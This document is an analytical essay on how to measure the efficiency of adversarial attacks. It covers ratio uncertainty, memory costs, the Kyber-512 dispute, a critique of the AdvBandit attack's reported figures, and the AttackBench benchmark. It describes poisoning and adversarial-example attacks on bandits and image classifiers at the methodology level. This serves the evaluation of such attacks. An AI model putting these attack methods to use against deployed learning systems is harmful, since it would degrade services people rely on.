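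Both parts of a ratio may be uncertain. If an attack causes 60 clicks of extra regret and takes between one and three seconds, the ratio lies between 20 and 60 clicks per second. That range extends further above 30, the value for a two-second run, than below it. A researcher who calculates an interval for the regret alone and divides it by the mean time will miss the uncertainty in the time.

The problem is worst for rare successes, because c/p divides by the success rate. One success in 100 attempts gives an estimate of 100 attempts per success. But a standard 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 0.025% to 5.4%, so the true number could be anywhere from 18 to about 4,000. With no successes in 100 attempts, the estimate is infinite, even though an attack with a true success rate of 3% would fail all 100 attempts about 5% of the time.

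To account for this, Huang resamples the tasks 20,000 times and recalculates the whole ratio each time. For the coding agent above, cost per completion with up to four attempts was 1.90 times the cost with one, with a 95% interval of 1.79 to 2.02. For some of the customer-service agents, a few resamples gave no finite value for the cost of the completions that the fourth attempt added. Huang reports no interval in those cases, because dropping those resamples would make the estimate look more certain than it is.

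### The cost of one more success

Health economists have to decide whether a better but more expensive treatment is worth its price. They usually divide its extra cost by its extra benefit compared with the existing treatment, for instance the extra dollars per additional year of healthy life. For attacks, we can turn this incremental ratio around:

(effect of B − effect of A) ÷ (cost of B − cost of A)

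Replacing the deterministic attack A with attack B raises success by 70 percentage points and adds nine seconds per case. The incremental ratio is about 0.078 successes per second, or roughly 13 seconds per extra success. A is still much more efficient by the simple ratio, but an evaluator who needs the extra successes now knows how long they take. If the attacker can recognize a success, running A on every case and B only where A fails takes nine seconds per case on average, compared with ten for B alone, and breaks at least as many cases.

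The average cost per success can be much lower than the cost of the last successes. In Huang's data, the coding agent's second attempt cost about $3.02 for each completion it added, the third $6.96 and the fourth $10.14. An operator who values a completed task at $5 should therefore stop after two attempts. Judging by the average of $1.32 per completion, the operator would wrongly conclude that all four were worthwhile.

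The incremental ratio compares an attack with a baseline. If the alternative to the attack is no attack, the formula subtracts the regret and computing time that would have occurred anyway. The result depends on the alternative, so comparing B with a single run of A would be misleading if running A ten times is worthwhile.

An incremental ratio is unreliable when two attacks cost nearly the same, because a small measurement error can change it enormously or reverse its sign. A negative ratio is also ambiguous, because B may succeed more often than A at lower cost or less often at higher cost. In either case, one attack is better on both measures, so no ratio is needed. When B succeeds more often but also costs more, somebody still has to decide how much an extra success is worth.

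### Charging for memory

Peak memory does not add up over attempts. A hundred one-second attempts take 100 seconds, but if they run one after another, they can all use the same eight gigabytes. The c/p formula assumes that repeating an attack k times uses k times as much of the resource, which Micciancio and Walter state as a condition in their definition. Peak memory does not meet this condition, so an attacker cannot use an attack's success per megabyte to work out how much memory a success will take.

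Cryptanalysts, who study how to break ciphers, often multiply memory by the time it is in use. Suppose one attack occupies 8 gigabytes for ten hours and another occupies 40 gigabytes for one hour. The first needs a fifth as much peak memory, but it uses 80 gigabyte-hours, while the second uses 40. If both succeed equally often and the attacker rents memory by the hour, the second is cheaper.

An attacker who owns a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, by contrast, can't run the 40-gigabyte attack at all, however efficient it is. For this attacker, memory is a capacity limit, and reducing an attack's memory use from 8 gigabytes to 4 gains nothing unless the attacker wants the freed memory for something else. A ratio with memory in the denominator would count that reduction as a doubling of efficiency.

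Some attacks can run faster by using more memory. Hellman (1980), in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, described a method for finding the key of a cipher with N possible keys. Without stored data, an attacker has to try up to N keys. Storing the result for every key in advance lets the attacker look up the answer immediately, but requires room for N entries. Hellman's method computes long chains of keys, in which each encryption result determines the next key, and stores only the two ends of each chain. To find a key, the attacker continues the chain from the observed result until it reaches a stored end, then recomputes that chain from its start.

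The time needed falls with the square of the memory, so doubling the memory cuts the time to a quarter. With N keys, time and memory are equal when both are N^(2/3). For a trillion keys, that is 100 million operations and 100 million stored words, instead of a trillion operations or a trillion stored words. In 2003, Oechslin's *Making a Faster Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* halved the number of calculations needed during the attack by changing how the chains are built.

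However, Hellman's attacker must first perform about N operations to build the table, so the method saves nothing on a single key. If the attacker uses the table for 1,000 keys, each key's share of the preparation is a billion operations. Adding the 100 million operations of the search brings the total to 1.1 billion per key, about 900 times fewer than trying every possible key. A paper that reported only the search would leave out most of the work.

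The comparison also depends on how we count memory. Multiplying time by memory gives 10¹⁶ for one search at the balanced point, compared with about 10¹² for an attacker who tries every key and stores almost nothing. By that measure the shortcut is 10,000 times worse. It becomes competitive if thousands of processors search for different keys in the same table at once, because each search then accounts for only a small share of the memory.

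### The dispute over Kyber-512

Kyber is an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers, and Kyber-512 is its smallest version. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wanted Kyber-512 to be about as hard to break as AES-128, a widely used cipher. NIST estimated that breaking AES-128 would take 2¹⁴³ gates, or elementary logic operations. Whether Kyber-512 met that standard came to depend on how to account for memory.

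The leading attacks on Kyber are sieves. A sieve collects a list of vectors and combines pairs to produce shorter ones, until one is short enough to reveal the secret. Bai, Laarhoven and Stehlé estimate in *Tuple lattice sieving* how the list grows with the problem's dimension. At dimension 400, roughly the size that matters for encryption, the main term of their formula gives 2⁸³ vectors. Combining vectors in threes reduces this to about 2⁷⁵, still far more than anyone could store. But a gate count treats every operation alike, no matter how far the data has to move.

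In November 2022, NIST wrote in *Parameter selection for the selected algorithms* that Kyber-512 was "a very close call" by gate count and might fall a few bits short. It expected that accounting for memory access would make up the difference. In a later explanation, it mentioned an estimate that memory access adds about 40 bits, taken from the documentation of NTRU Prime, a rival encryption method. Daniel J. Bernstein, one of NTRU Prime's designers, had summarized the underlying model a few months before in *Improved Dual Lattice Attack* (2022). In that model, reading one bit from a memory of N bits is equivalent to √N/2⁵ bit operations. For a memory of 2⁹⁰ bits, that comes to 2⁴⁰ operations.

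Bernstein (2023), in *Re: Kyber security level?*, accused NIST of a calculation error and recommended that it stop standardizing Kyber-512. In an accompanying blog post, Bernstein described the error as multiplying two costs that NIST should have added. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has 2¹⁰⁰ iterations, and each needs 2²⁰ arithmetic operations plus memory access equivalent to 2³⁰ operations. The total is 2¹⁰⁰ × (2²⁰ + 2³⁰), or about 2¹³⁰. Multiplying the 2¹²⁰ arithmetic operations by 2³⁰ for memory access would instead give 2¹⁵⁰, about a million times too high.

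Bernstein argued that NIST had done this with Kyber-512. Kyber's designers estimated 2¹⁵¹ bit operations without memory costs, and adding 40 bits would make that 2¹⁹¹. NTRU Prime's method gave only 2¹⁵⁴ for Kyber-512 with memory costs included. Bernstein considered both 2¹⁵¹ and 2¹⁵⁴ uncomfortably close to 2¹⁴³, because the estimates were uncertain and attacks had improved since.

Ray Perlner replied for NIST in the same thread that the two figures weren't comparable. The 151 includes several factors that the 154 leaves out, such as the number of times an attack has to run the sieve. Without those factors, the figures are 118 without memory and 154 with it, a gap of 36 bits. Many of the omitted factors would multiply the memory costs as well. Perlner added that NIST did not consider 2¹⁹¹ an accurate estimate and had cited NTRU Prime's method as one of several imperfect ones.

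The cryptographer Chris Peikert supported NIST with a small example. If an algorithm works on 2⁹ bits and fetching each one takes 2⁶ operations, memory access takes 2⁹ × 2⁶ = 2¹⁵ operations, so multiplying is clearly right here. Bernstein's objection is also sound as arithmetic, because the 118 refers to iterations and excludes the operations inside each one. The 36-bit gap therefore includes work already in the gate count of 2¹⁵¹. The two sides disagree about how many of those 2¹⁵¹ operations need data from distant memory. Multiplying is about right if nearly all of them do, but it greatly overstates the total if a sieve fetches a batch of data and then does a lot of arithmetic on it nearby. Peikert found NIST's conclusion plausible but had not seen detailed calculations that settled the size of the effect.

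NIST's conclusion did not depend on the full 40 bits. A post in *Structure of memory access in sieving* (2023) quotes NIST's argument that Kyber-512 needed only 6 bits from memory costs, while the low estimate was about 20. John Mattsson of Ericsson went further and treated memory as a capacity limit. Mattsson thought a shortfall of a few bits did not matter in practice, because the attacks need impossible amounts of memory anyway.

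Later estimates of how much memory adds are well below 40 bits. Slides by Zhao, Ding and Yang for *Sieving with Streamed Memory Access* quote a NIST document's estimate that attacking Kyber-512 takes about 2¹⁴⁷ gates, or about 2¹⁶⁰ with memory access included, a difference of 13 bits. Jaques (2024), in *Memory adds no cost to lattice sieving*, redesigned sieves to move data more efficiently and estimated that memory adds between 7 and 23 bits across the versions of Kyber. The title refers to how costs grow as problems become very large on a three-dimensional computer, not to costs at the sizes people use.

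In *Sieving with Streaming Memory Access*, Zhao, Ding and Yang (2025) implemented and tested a sieve that reads most of its data in long sequences, which is much faster than reading from scattered locations in memory. They solved a test problem of dimension 183 in 30 days on one server with 0.87 terabytes of memory. A rival sieve needs fewer logic operations in theory for very large problems, but it was much slower at around dimension 200, and they expect it to remain slower at about 400. Bernstein (2024) concluded from the work that memory costs "practically disappear". The experiments stop far short of the dimensions used in encryption, so that conclusion still relies on extrapolation. NIST kept Kyber-512 and published it as a standard in 2024 under the name ML-KEM-512.

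## Regret per second and per megabyte in an attack on contextual bandits

A contextual bandit is a bandit algorithm that also uses information about the current case, such as the age and reading history of a visitor to a news site. It gets no data on whether the visitor would have clicked on a different article, so it has to occasionally try articles it has little data on. Telikani and Gandomi's attack, AdvBandit, targets neural contextual bandits, which predict rewards with a neural network. The attacker sees the description of each option and the bandit's choice, and can alter the descriptions slightly before the bandit receives them. The attacker doesn't see the rewards or the bandit's internals, so it trains a second neural network to imitate the bandit's choices and uses it to find harmful alterations. Because the bandit keeps changing, the attacker retrains this network every 100 rounds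 on the 400 most recent rounds. The retraining takes about a third of the attack's running time.

AdvBandit does more damage than the older attack used for comparison, but it also takes more time and memory. The AdvBandit paper reports regret per second and regret per megabyte for both attacks, and each attack does better on one of the two ratios.

### What earlier papers count as cost

Most earlier papers on bandit attacks define cost as Jun and colleagues do, by what the attacker changes. Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits*, imagine an attacker who breaks into a news site at night, just before the site updates its algorithm, and alters the clicks it recorded during the day. The attacker wants the site to show a certain article to a certain type of visitor. The cost is the size of the changes relative to the original rewards:

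effort ratio = √(sum of squared changes ÷ sum of squared original rewards)

All 100 simulated attacks succeeded, with a median effort ratio of 0.26. The ratio does not measure the share of rewards changed, although Ma and colleagues take it to mean that the attacker manipulates about 26% of the rewards. In their experiment on click records from Yahoo, the attacker changed 82 of 8,000 records, or 1.0%, to mislead the algorithm about the most common type of visitor, yet the effort ratio was 0.57. The ratio was high because few visitors had clicked on anything. Each altered record went from 0 to 1, so the squared changes add up to 82, and a ratio of 0.57 implies only about 250 clicks in the original data.

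Liu and Shroff used the same ratio for their attacks on stored data. In *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2020) study attacks made while the learner is running, and they add up the size of the changes over all rounds. They measure a change to a reward as the difference between the true and altered values, and a change to a visitor's description as the square root of the summed squared changes to the visitor's features. They call an attack on rewards successful only if the total change grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because otherwise it might exceed the learner's loss.

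In *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021), Liu and Lai study an attacker who replaces the learner's chosen action with another. They count the rounds in which this happens, so "efficient" in their title means that the attacker interferes in few rounds, however long the computation takes. Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah are more concerned with computation in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-Dimensional Offline Bandits* (2026). They attack bandit algorithms that pick the best of several AI models, and use heuristics to keep the computation manageable.

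Telikani and Gandomi use both of the older definitions. Their problem statement limits the total size of the changes, but their algorithm deducts one from the budget for each round it attacks. The experiments also count attacked rounds. In the standard setting, AdvBandit attacks at most 200 of 5,000 rounds and changes no feature by more than 0.3.

### Two ratios and two winners

The comparison of time and memory use covers three datasets: Yelp restaurant ratings, MovieLens film ratings, and Disin, a collection of real and fake news articles. In each round, the learner chooses among ten options. One has a reward of 1 and the others 0, so each wrong choice adds one unit of regret. The older attack is adapted from the one by Ma and colleagues. The ratios in the table are the paper's regret figures divided by its figures for time and memory.

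| Dataset | Attack | Regret | Seconds | Megabytes | Regret per second | Regret per megabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | AdvBandit | 616 | 140.6 | 223 | 4.38 | 2.76 |
| Yelp | Ma and colleagues | 211 | 40.0 | 181 | 5.28 | 1.17 |
| MovieLens | AdvBandit | 683 | 139.0 | 223 | 4.91 | 3.06 |
| MovieLens | Ma and colleagues | 226 | 37.8 | 181 | 5.98 | 1.25 |
| Disin | AdvBandit | 573 | 118.5 | 144 | 4.84 | 3.98 |
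| Disin | Ma and colleagues | 191 | 32.2 | 102 | 5.93 | 1.87 |
| Average | AdvBandit | 624 | 132.7 | 197 | 4.70 | 3.17 |
| Average | Ma and colleagues | 209 | 36.7 | 155 | 5.71 | 1.35 |

AdvBandit causes about three times as much regret as the older attack but takes 3.6 times as long, so by the paper's averages it causes 0.82 times as much regret per second. It uses only 1.3 times as much memory, so it causes 2.32 times as much regret per megabyte. The ranking depends on which resource is measured, because AdvBandit scores higher on any resource whose use rises by a smaller factor than regret does.

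(The paper's text gives the average regret per megabyte as 2.76 for AdvBandit and 1.16 for the older attack, but these are the Yelp figures. Dividing average regret by average memory gives 3.17 and 1.35. The slip hardly affects the comparison, since both numbers are too low by a similar proportion.)

Telikani and Gandomi prefer AdvBandit despite its lower regret per second. They argue that the purpose of testing a system is finding its weaknesses, "not minimizing computational cost", and that both attacks finish within two to three minutes. This is persuasive for a tester with one system to examine, because 96 extra seconds of computing matter very little. But the argument doesn't depend on either ratio, and would be just as good if AdvBandit had half the older attack's regret per second, as long as it still finished in a few minutes.

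The paper doesn't compare the attacks by regret gained per extra second, but its figures can be used to calculate this. AdvBandit adds 415 units of regret and takes 96 seconds longer than the older attack, a gain of about 4.3 units per extra second. This is somewhat lower than the older attack's average of 5.7 units per second, but it measures what a tester gets by switching attacks.

The other comparison multiplies memory by running time, as if the attacker rented memory by the second. AdvBandit uses about 26,100 megabyte-seconds and the older attack about 5,700. AdvBandit causes only 0.65 times as much regret per megabyte-second as the older attack. Its advantage per megabyte disappears because it occupies the memory for much longer.

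### Attacking every round

Telikani and Gandomi also tested a version of AdvBandit that attacks all 5,000 rounds. On Yelp, against a learner called R-NeuralUCB that tries to discount suspicious data, it produced the highest regret in this set of tests:

| Version | Regret | Seconds | Regret per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack every round | 721 | 1,847.2 | 0.39 |
| Standard, 200 attacks | 673 | 142.3 | 4.73 |
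| Random changes, no optimization | 134 | 87.6 | 1.53 |

The most damaging version ranks last by this ratio, well behind one that makes random changes. A tester who cares only about the worst case would choose the version that attacks every round. But the additional 48 units take another 1,705 seconds, a gain of only about 0.03 units per extra second. The gain could also be due to chance, as the paper reports a spread of ±63 around the 721 and ±52 around the 673.

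The 1,847 seconds are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Telikani and Gandomi also report that 400 attacks take 389 seconds on average over the three datasets and that running time grows faster than the number of attacks. Even with proportional growth, 5,000 attacks would take almost 4,900 seconds.

The risk of detection is a better reason to attack fewer rounds than computing time is. Attacking every round raises the detection rate from 0.19 to 0.42. If this rate is the share of attacked rounds that a defender notices, the defender would notice about 2,100 attacks instead of 38.

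Regret per attacked round is the efficiency ratio closest to the older definitions of cost. In the paper's table of results for different attack budgets, this ratio falls from a peak of 2.2 at 50 attacks to 1.8 at 400, although Telikani and Gandomi write that it peaks at 200 and give that as a reason for making 200 the standard. The decline isn't steady, since going from 300 attacks to 350 adds 120 units of regret, or 2.4 per attack, more than any other step. At most, these figures support 200 as a reasonable compromise.

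### Spare seconds and delays

The numbers of rounds and attacks are fixed in these experiments, so a faster attack can't use the time it saves to cause more regret. The older attack finishes its 5,000 rounds in 36.7 seconds and causes 209 units of regret, while AdvBandit takes 132.7 seconds and causes 624. At its rate of 5.7 units per second, the older attack would cause about 760 units in 132.7 seconds, more than AdvBandit does, but no more visitors arrive after its 5,000 rounds.

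The calculation changes for an attacker with many targets and one computer. Suppose each target is a separate site with 5,000 visits. In an hour, the computer could run AdvBandit against 27 sites and cause about 16,900 units of regret, or run the older attack against 98 sites and cause about 20,500. The older attack does more total damage if 98 sites are available. If only 27 are available, AdvBandit does three times as much damage as the older attack. Regret per second therefore ranks the attacks correctly only if the attacker never runs out of targets.

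For a live attack, the delay in each round may matter more than the total running time. The attacker has to alter an option's description before the learner chooses, and a system that waits too long for its data may raise an alarm or carry on without it. Averaged over 5,000 rounds, AdvBandit takes about 27 milliseconds per round and the older attack about 7. If the system allowed only 10 milliseconds, AdvBandit would miss the deadline in an average round, and its regret per second would be irrelevant. Both attacks would meet a 50-millisecond deadline on average.

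Some delays are much longer than the mean of 27 milliseconds. Telikani and Gandomi attribute 34% of AdvBandit's running time to retraining its imitation of the learner, which is about 45 seconds over some 50 retrainings, or 0.9 seconds each. Another 26% goes on work that depends only on the number of attacks, or about 0.17 seconds for each of the 200 attacked rounds. An attacker might be able to retrain in the background or on a second computer, so the longest pauses need not delay a visitor. Otherwise, the few slowest rounds could reveal the attack. A study of live attacks should therefore report the longest delays as well as the mean.

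The attack that Ma and colleagues originally described has no such deadline. Their attacker works on stored data between two updates of the site's algorithm, so the computation can take 37 seconds or 37 minutes as long as it finishes before the next update.

### Conflicting figures for regret

Telikani and Gandomi report several different results for what appears to be the same experiment. Three of their tables give AdvBandit's regret on Yelp against R-NeuralUCB with a budget of 200 attacks. They also use Yelp and 200 attacks to compare running time and memory, but don't name the learner in that table.

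| Subject of the table | Regret | Seconds | Regret per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing parts of the attack | 673 | 142.3 | 4.7 |
| Number of adjustable settings | 573 | 26.4 | 21.7 |
| Size of the attack budget | 393 | Not given | |
| Cost comparison | 616 | 140.6 | 4.4 |

The first two regret figures differ by a single digit, and their rows have the same spread, success rate and detection rate, so one of the figures may be a typing error. A wrong digit can't explain the 393 or why one run takes more than five times as long as the other.

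These differences are large enough to change the result. In the comparison of computing resources, the older attack causes 5.3 units per second on Yelp. If AdvBandit causes 573 units in 26.4 seconds, it is about four times as efficient as the older attack. If it causes 393 units in 140.6 seconds, it is about half as efficient. The published 0.83 for Yelp lies between these two ratios, and the paper doesn't explain which of its runs to trust.

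The two tables differ mainly in their figures for AdvBandit. The older attack's regret is similar in both, at 219 in the budget table and 211 in the cost comparison. But AdvBandit causes 1.8 times as much regret as the older attack in the budget table and 2.9 times as much in the cost comparison.

The ratios also include regret that the learner would have had anyway. AdvBandit attacked only 200 rounds, and each round adds at most one unit of regret, so at least 473 of the 673 units arose in rounds it did not attack. Some of that regret may come from earlier attacks that corrupted what the learner had learned, and the rest would have occurred without any attack. The paper plots the regret of an unattacked learner but uses total regret in its ratios.

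Subtracting the regret the learner would have had without an attack could reverse the comparison of regret per second. On the paper's average figures, AdvBandit causes more extra regret per second if this baseline is just over 50 units or higher. If the baseline is 100, for example, AdvBandit causes 524 extra units, or 3.9 per second, and the older attack causes 109, or 3.0 per second.

The paper gives mixed evidence on whether the true figure is above or below 50. The version of AdvBandit that makes random changes had a total regret of 134 on Yelp, and much of that may be from the learner's ordinary mistakes. But in the budget table, one of the weaker attacks had a total regret of only 36 with 50 attacked rounds, which suggests that ordinary mistakes in those runs caused a regret of less than 50.

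### The choice of baseline

The attack by Ma and colleagues is labelled the "best baseline" in the cost comparison and described as the fastest one in the text. It is the fastest of the five older attacks on all three datasets, but not the most damaging. In the budget table, the attack by Liu and Lai causes more regret at every budget. With 200 attacks, this strongest rival causes 231 units of regret, and AdvBandit causes about 1.7 times as much.

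Combining the budget table with the running times on Yelp gives regret per second for more of the attacks. Besides the bandit attacks, Telikani and Gandomi include an attack that Ilyas and colleagues designed for image classifiers.

| Attack | Regret, 200 attacks | Seconds | Regret per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 219 | 40.0 | 5.5 |
| Liu and Lai | 231 | 46.3 | 5.0 |
| AdvBandit | 393 | 140.6 | 2.8 |
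| Garcelon and colleagues | 114 | 52.4 | 2.2 |
| Ilyas and colleagues | 102 | 96.1 | 1.1 |

AdvBandit is in the middle by this measure, although the running times come from a different table than the regret. The paper says that AdvBandit is 3.5 to 3.7 times slower than the baselines, but this is true only of the fastest baseline. On Yelp, AdvBandit takes about three times as long as the attack by Liu and Lai and about one and a half times as long as the one by Ilyas and colleagues.

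The older attacks also assume different kinds of access to the learner. Ma and colleagues' original attacker knows the learning algorithm, has all of its stored data and changes past rewards. Liu and Lai's attacker changes actions. Garcelon and colleagues change rewards in some attacks and descriptions in others, and their attack on descriptions can calculate which option the learner is about to choose. Telikani and Gandomi had to adapt these methods to a common experiment, and they write that the baselines "assume direct gradient access or use fixed heuristics". AdvBandit has to observe the learner to infer information that some of the older attacks may have directly.

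In one of the paper's own tests, replacing AdvBandit's imitation of the learner with the true rewards cut its running time on Yelp from 142.3 seconds to 89.5. Regret was 628 instead of 673, a difference smaller than the spread of either result. That works out to 7.0 units of regret per second, compared with 5.3 for the older attack in the cost comparison. AdvBandit's lower score in the published comparison may therefore reflect its lack of access to the true rewards, which the ratio doesn't account for.

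The number of attacks is uncertain too. According to the setup section, Liu and Lai's attack alters every round, while the tables list it with a budget of 200. Its regret in the tables rises with the budget, which suggests that the budget did limit it, but the paper doesn't explain how.

Total regret may also be a poor way to judge an older attack, which Ma and colleagues designed to change the choice for one type of visitor. In their Yahoo experiment, the most common type accounted for 5,508 of 163,667 test visits, or 3.4%. An attack could succeed on all of those visits and add little to total regret. Their attack also affected other visitors, changing the algorithm's choice of article for 54% of test visits, but they treat this as a side effect that makes the attack easier to detect.

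### Memory and running time

Telikani and Gandomi attribute 128 of AdvBandit's 223 megabytes on Yelp to the neural networks that imitate the learner, and 91.6 to a matrix that compares past attacks with one another. If each entry takes eight bytes, a 200-by-200 matrix like this one needs 0.32 megabytes. The paper's larger figure includes several related matrices and the overhead of the software library, but even ten matrices of that size would need only 3.2 megabytes.

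The networks raise the same question. The paper gives 10,433 adjustable parameters for the reward network. Training requires about four numbers for each parameter, which comes to 0.33 megabytes at eight bytes per number. A second network of the same size would double that to 0.67, still far below 128. Regret per megabyte therefore seems to depend mostly on the software's overhead, and little on the data the attack has to store. (How to measure memory is a separate problem that affects other attacks too.)

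Memory use also changes oddly between datasets. The resource-use table lists 20 features for Yelp and eight for Disin, and the networks' memory falls by exactly the same proportion, from 128 megabytes on Yelp to 51.2 on Disin. But in the paper's description, the number of features affects only the first layer of the network. Removing 12 features would eliminate about 1,500 of the 10,433 parameters, or 15%, and should hardly change the software overhead. The figures look more like the output of a scaling formula than measurements. The setup section, however, gives Disin 300 features, and part of the text on resource use calls the third dataset "Synthetic", so the Disin results may not all come from the same data.

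For the older attack, the paper gives only total memory use: 181 megabytes on Yelp and MovieLens, and 102 on Disin. Each total is 42 megabytes less than AdvBandit's. The paper doesn't explain why the older attack needs so much, since networks and a matrix account for nearly all of AdvBandit's memory and the older attack apparently needs neither. AdvBandit's lead in regret per megabyte, the paper's strongest efficiency result, depends on these unexplained totals. If the older attack actually needed less than about 76 megabytes on Yelp, it would beat AdvBandit there on regret per megabyte as well as per second.

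The result for time is just as easy to reverse, but in AdvBandit's favor. AdvBandit would match the older attack's average regret per second if it finished in 109 seconds instead of 133, or about 18% less time. Telikani and Gandomi propose an approximation to the matrix calculations that they expect to make AdvBandit five times faster and reduce regret by less than 2%. That speedup seems impossible for the whole attack, since those calculations take at most 26% of the running time. But making the calculations alone five times faster would cut the total to about 105 seconds. Even with 2% less regret, AdvBandit would then cause 5.8 units of regret per second, slightly more than the older attack's 5.7.

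Changing machines could have a similar effect if the new machine speeds up one attack more than the other. According to the paper's setup section, all experiments ran on a computer with an Nvidia RTX 5070 graphics card, but its cost analysis names an Nvidia V100.

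## Equal numbers of model evaluations in attacks on classifiers

AttackBench, a benchmark for attacks on image classifiers, gives each attack the same maximum number of forward and backward passes through the target model, because this number, unlike running time, doesn't depend on the speed of the machine. Cinà and colleagues, who presented AttackBench at the AAAI conference in 2025, argue that papers on new attacks usually compare attacks under different computing budgets, which favors those that do more computation.

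### Counting passes instead of iterations

Many white-box attacks on classifiers make one forward and one backward pass in each iteration, so they complete 1,000 iterations in 2,000 passes. Others need more passes per iteration. In the AttackBench results, one version of the EAD attack made about five backward passes for every forward pass. If each iteration takes six passes, 2,000 passes allow only 333 iterations.

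Some attacks also repeat their whole search. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) uses a numerical weight to balance fooling the model against keeping the change small. Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, point out that CW has to restart its optimization for each weight it tries. If it tries nine weights with 1,000 iterations each, it runs 9,000 iterations in total, not the "1,000 iterations" a paper might report.

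AttackBench allows 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image. To enforce this without rewriting the attacks, Cinà and colleagues put the classifier inside a program that counts the passes for each image. After the cap, the program returns the correct category and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but can't make progress. The program also saves the smallest successful change found so far, because some attacks return the last image they tried even if an earlier one was better.

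The benchmark uses all the test images in CIFAR-10 and 5,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Of the five CIFAR-10 classifiers, one is undefended and four have different defenses, one of which makes gradients hard to use. On ImageNet, one classifier is undefended and three were trained with adversarial examples.

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and, where possible, from the attacks' developers. They report 815 experiments, but the runs they list add up to 650, with all 102 implementations tested on five classifiers and 35 of them on the other four.

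The researchers ran every attack with its default settings, except that they shortened CW to fit under the cap. This avoids tuning some attacks more than others, but Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to tune an attack to each defense.

### From distances to an optimality score

For each image, AttackBench records the size of the smallest perturbation that the attack used to fool the classifier. It uses these sizes to plot robust accuracy against the perturbation limit ε. The curve starts at the classifier's ordinary accuracy at ε = 0 and falls as ε rises. A stronger attack makes the curve fall sooner, so the area under it is smaller.

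A second curve, the best-known result, uses the smallest distance that any attack in the pool found for each image. It reaches zero at a limit called ε₀, where at least one attack has broken every image. An attack's score on this classifier, its local optimality, is

(ρ × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) ÷ (ρ × ε₀ − area under the best-known curve)

where ρ is the classifier's accuracy without an attack and both areas run from zero to ε₀. The product ρ × ε₀ is the area that an attack would leave if it never succeeded. The score is therefore the area the attack removes, as a share of the area that the pooled attacks remove. An attack that matches the pool on every image scores 1, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0.

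In a small example, a classifier gets three images right, and two attacks need the following changes to fool it, in brightness steps:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Area under the curve | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 | 6 | 10 | 5.67 | 81% |
| Attack B | 3 | 3 | 10 | 5.33 | 88% |
| Best known | 1 | 3 | 10 | 4.67 | 100% |

Each image adds a strip to the area with a height of one-third and a width equal to its distance, so the area equals the average distance. Here ε₀ is 10 and ρ is 1. Attack A removes 10 − 5.67 = 4.33 of the area and the pool removes 5.33, so A scores 81%. B scores 88% by the same calculation.

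Suppose someone adds attack C, which needs 1, 3 and 4 steps. It matches the pool on the first two images and improves on it only for the third. But ε₀ falls from 10 to 4, and any distance above 4 now counts as 4. The areas become 3 for A, 3.33 for B and 2.67 for the pool, so A scores 75% and B scores 50%. Adding C has reversed the ranking of A and B.

This happens because the hardest image sets the scale for all the others. Suppose the best attack needs a change of one step for nearly every image, and a rival always needs a change 10% larger. The rival scores about 90% if the hardest image needs 2 steps, and about 99% if it needs 10. A gap of a few percentage points may be large or small in practice, and scores from different classifiers aren't on quite the same scale. A paper that quotes an optimality score should also state which attacks were in the pool and when.

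AttackBench accepts results for new attacks and recalculates the old scores from stored data, without rerunning the old attacks. *AttackBenchLib* (Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues), a later software library for the same method, includes SuperDeepFool, an attack that the 2025 paper did not test.

### No attack is best everywhere

An attack's overall score, its global optimality, is its average over the classifiers for a dataset. AttackBench ranks attacks separately for four ways of measuring a change to an image. These were the winners:

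| Measure of the change | Best on CIFAR-10 | Score | Best on ImageNet | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of values altered | σ-zero | 98.4% | σ-zero | 99.8% |
| Sum of the changes | PDPGD | 93.2% | APGD | 98.0% |
| Square root of the summed squares | DDN and APGD | 92.9% | DDN | 98.6% |
| Largest single change | Targeted APGD | 97.6% | Targeted APGD | 99.2% |

None of these attacks reached 100%, so for each one, another attack found a smaller change on at least some images. This supports the advice to pool several attacks when testing a defense.

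In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues complain that existing attacks come with different threat models and "incomparable definitions of optimality". AttackBench gives them a common definition, but no single attack is best on all four measures. σ-zero and DDN each work with only one measure. PDPGD works with all four, but on CIFAR-10 its score drops from 93.2% for the sum of the changes to 39.3% for the number of values altered. FMN scores between 85% and 91% on all four measures but is never first.

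Results also vary greatly between classifiers. When the measure is the largest single change, an attack called FAB averages 97.8% on four of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, enough for third place. On the classifier with obscured gradients, it scores only 0.6%. It found changes that worked for 99.9% of the images, but they were far larger than necessary. This one result lowers FAB's overall average to 78.3% and puts it outside the top five.

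Members of the AttackBench team helped develop the σ-zero, DDN and FMN attacks, as well as AdvLib, one of the best-performing libraries. The team has published its code, so others can check the rankings. But the cap corresponds to the 1,000-iteration budget common in this field, and team members co-wrote three of the four papers the team cites for that convention. Attacks designed around 1,000 iterations have an advantage over attacks whose default settings assume more or fewer.

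### Different versions of the same attack

Implementations of the same attack can differ widely in strength. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations measured by the sum of the changes, APGD scores 90.9% in its developers' own code and about 26% in a library called ART. Cinà and colleagues traced this to ART's default of starting the attack from five random points instead of one, which uses up the attack's passes before it has tried the smaller perturbation limits. Five starting points are sensible for testing a single limit with no cap on passes, so part of the gap comes from a mismatch between ART's settings and the benchmark's rules.

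Across the individual classifiers, the developers' code averages about 91% and AdvLib's version of APGD about 81%, so *Evaluating the Evaluators* is wrong to credit the 90.9% to AdvLib's version.

On ImageNet, AdvLib's version is much stronger than the original. It scores 95.9% on one measure and 97.0% on another, while the developers' code scores 36.2% and 39.1%. The two versions use different loss functions, the formulas that tell an attack how close it is to fooling the model. Cinà and colleagues point to this difference, but they don't report a test that changes only the loss function. (Their summary table also contradicts the first of these gaps, because it lists the two versions as performing similarly.)

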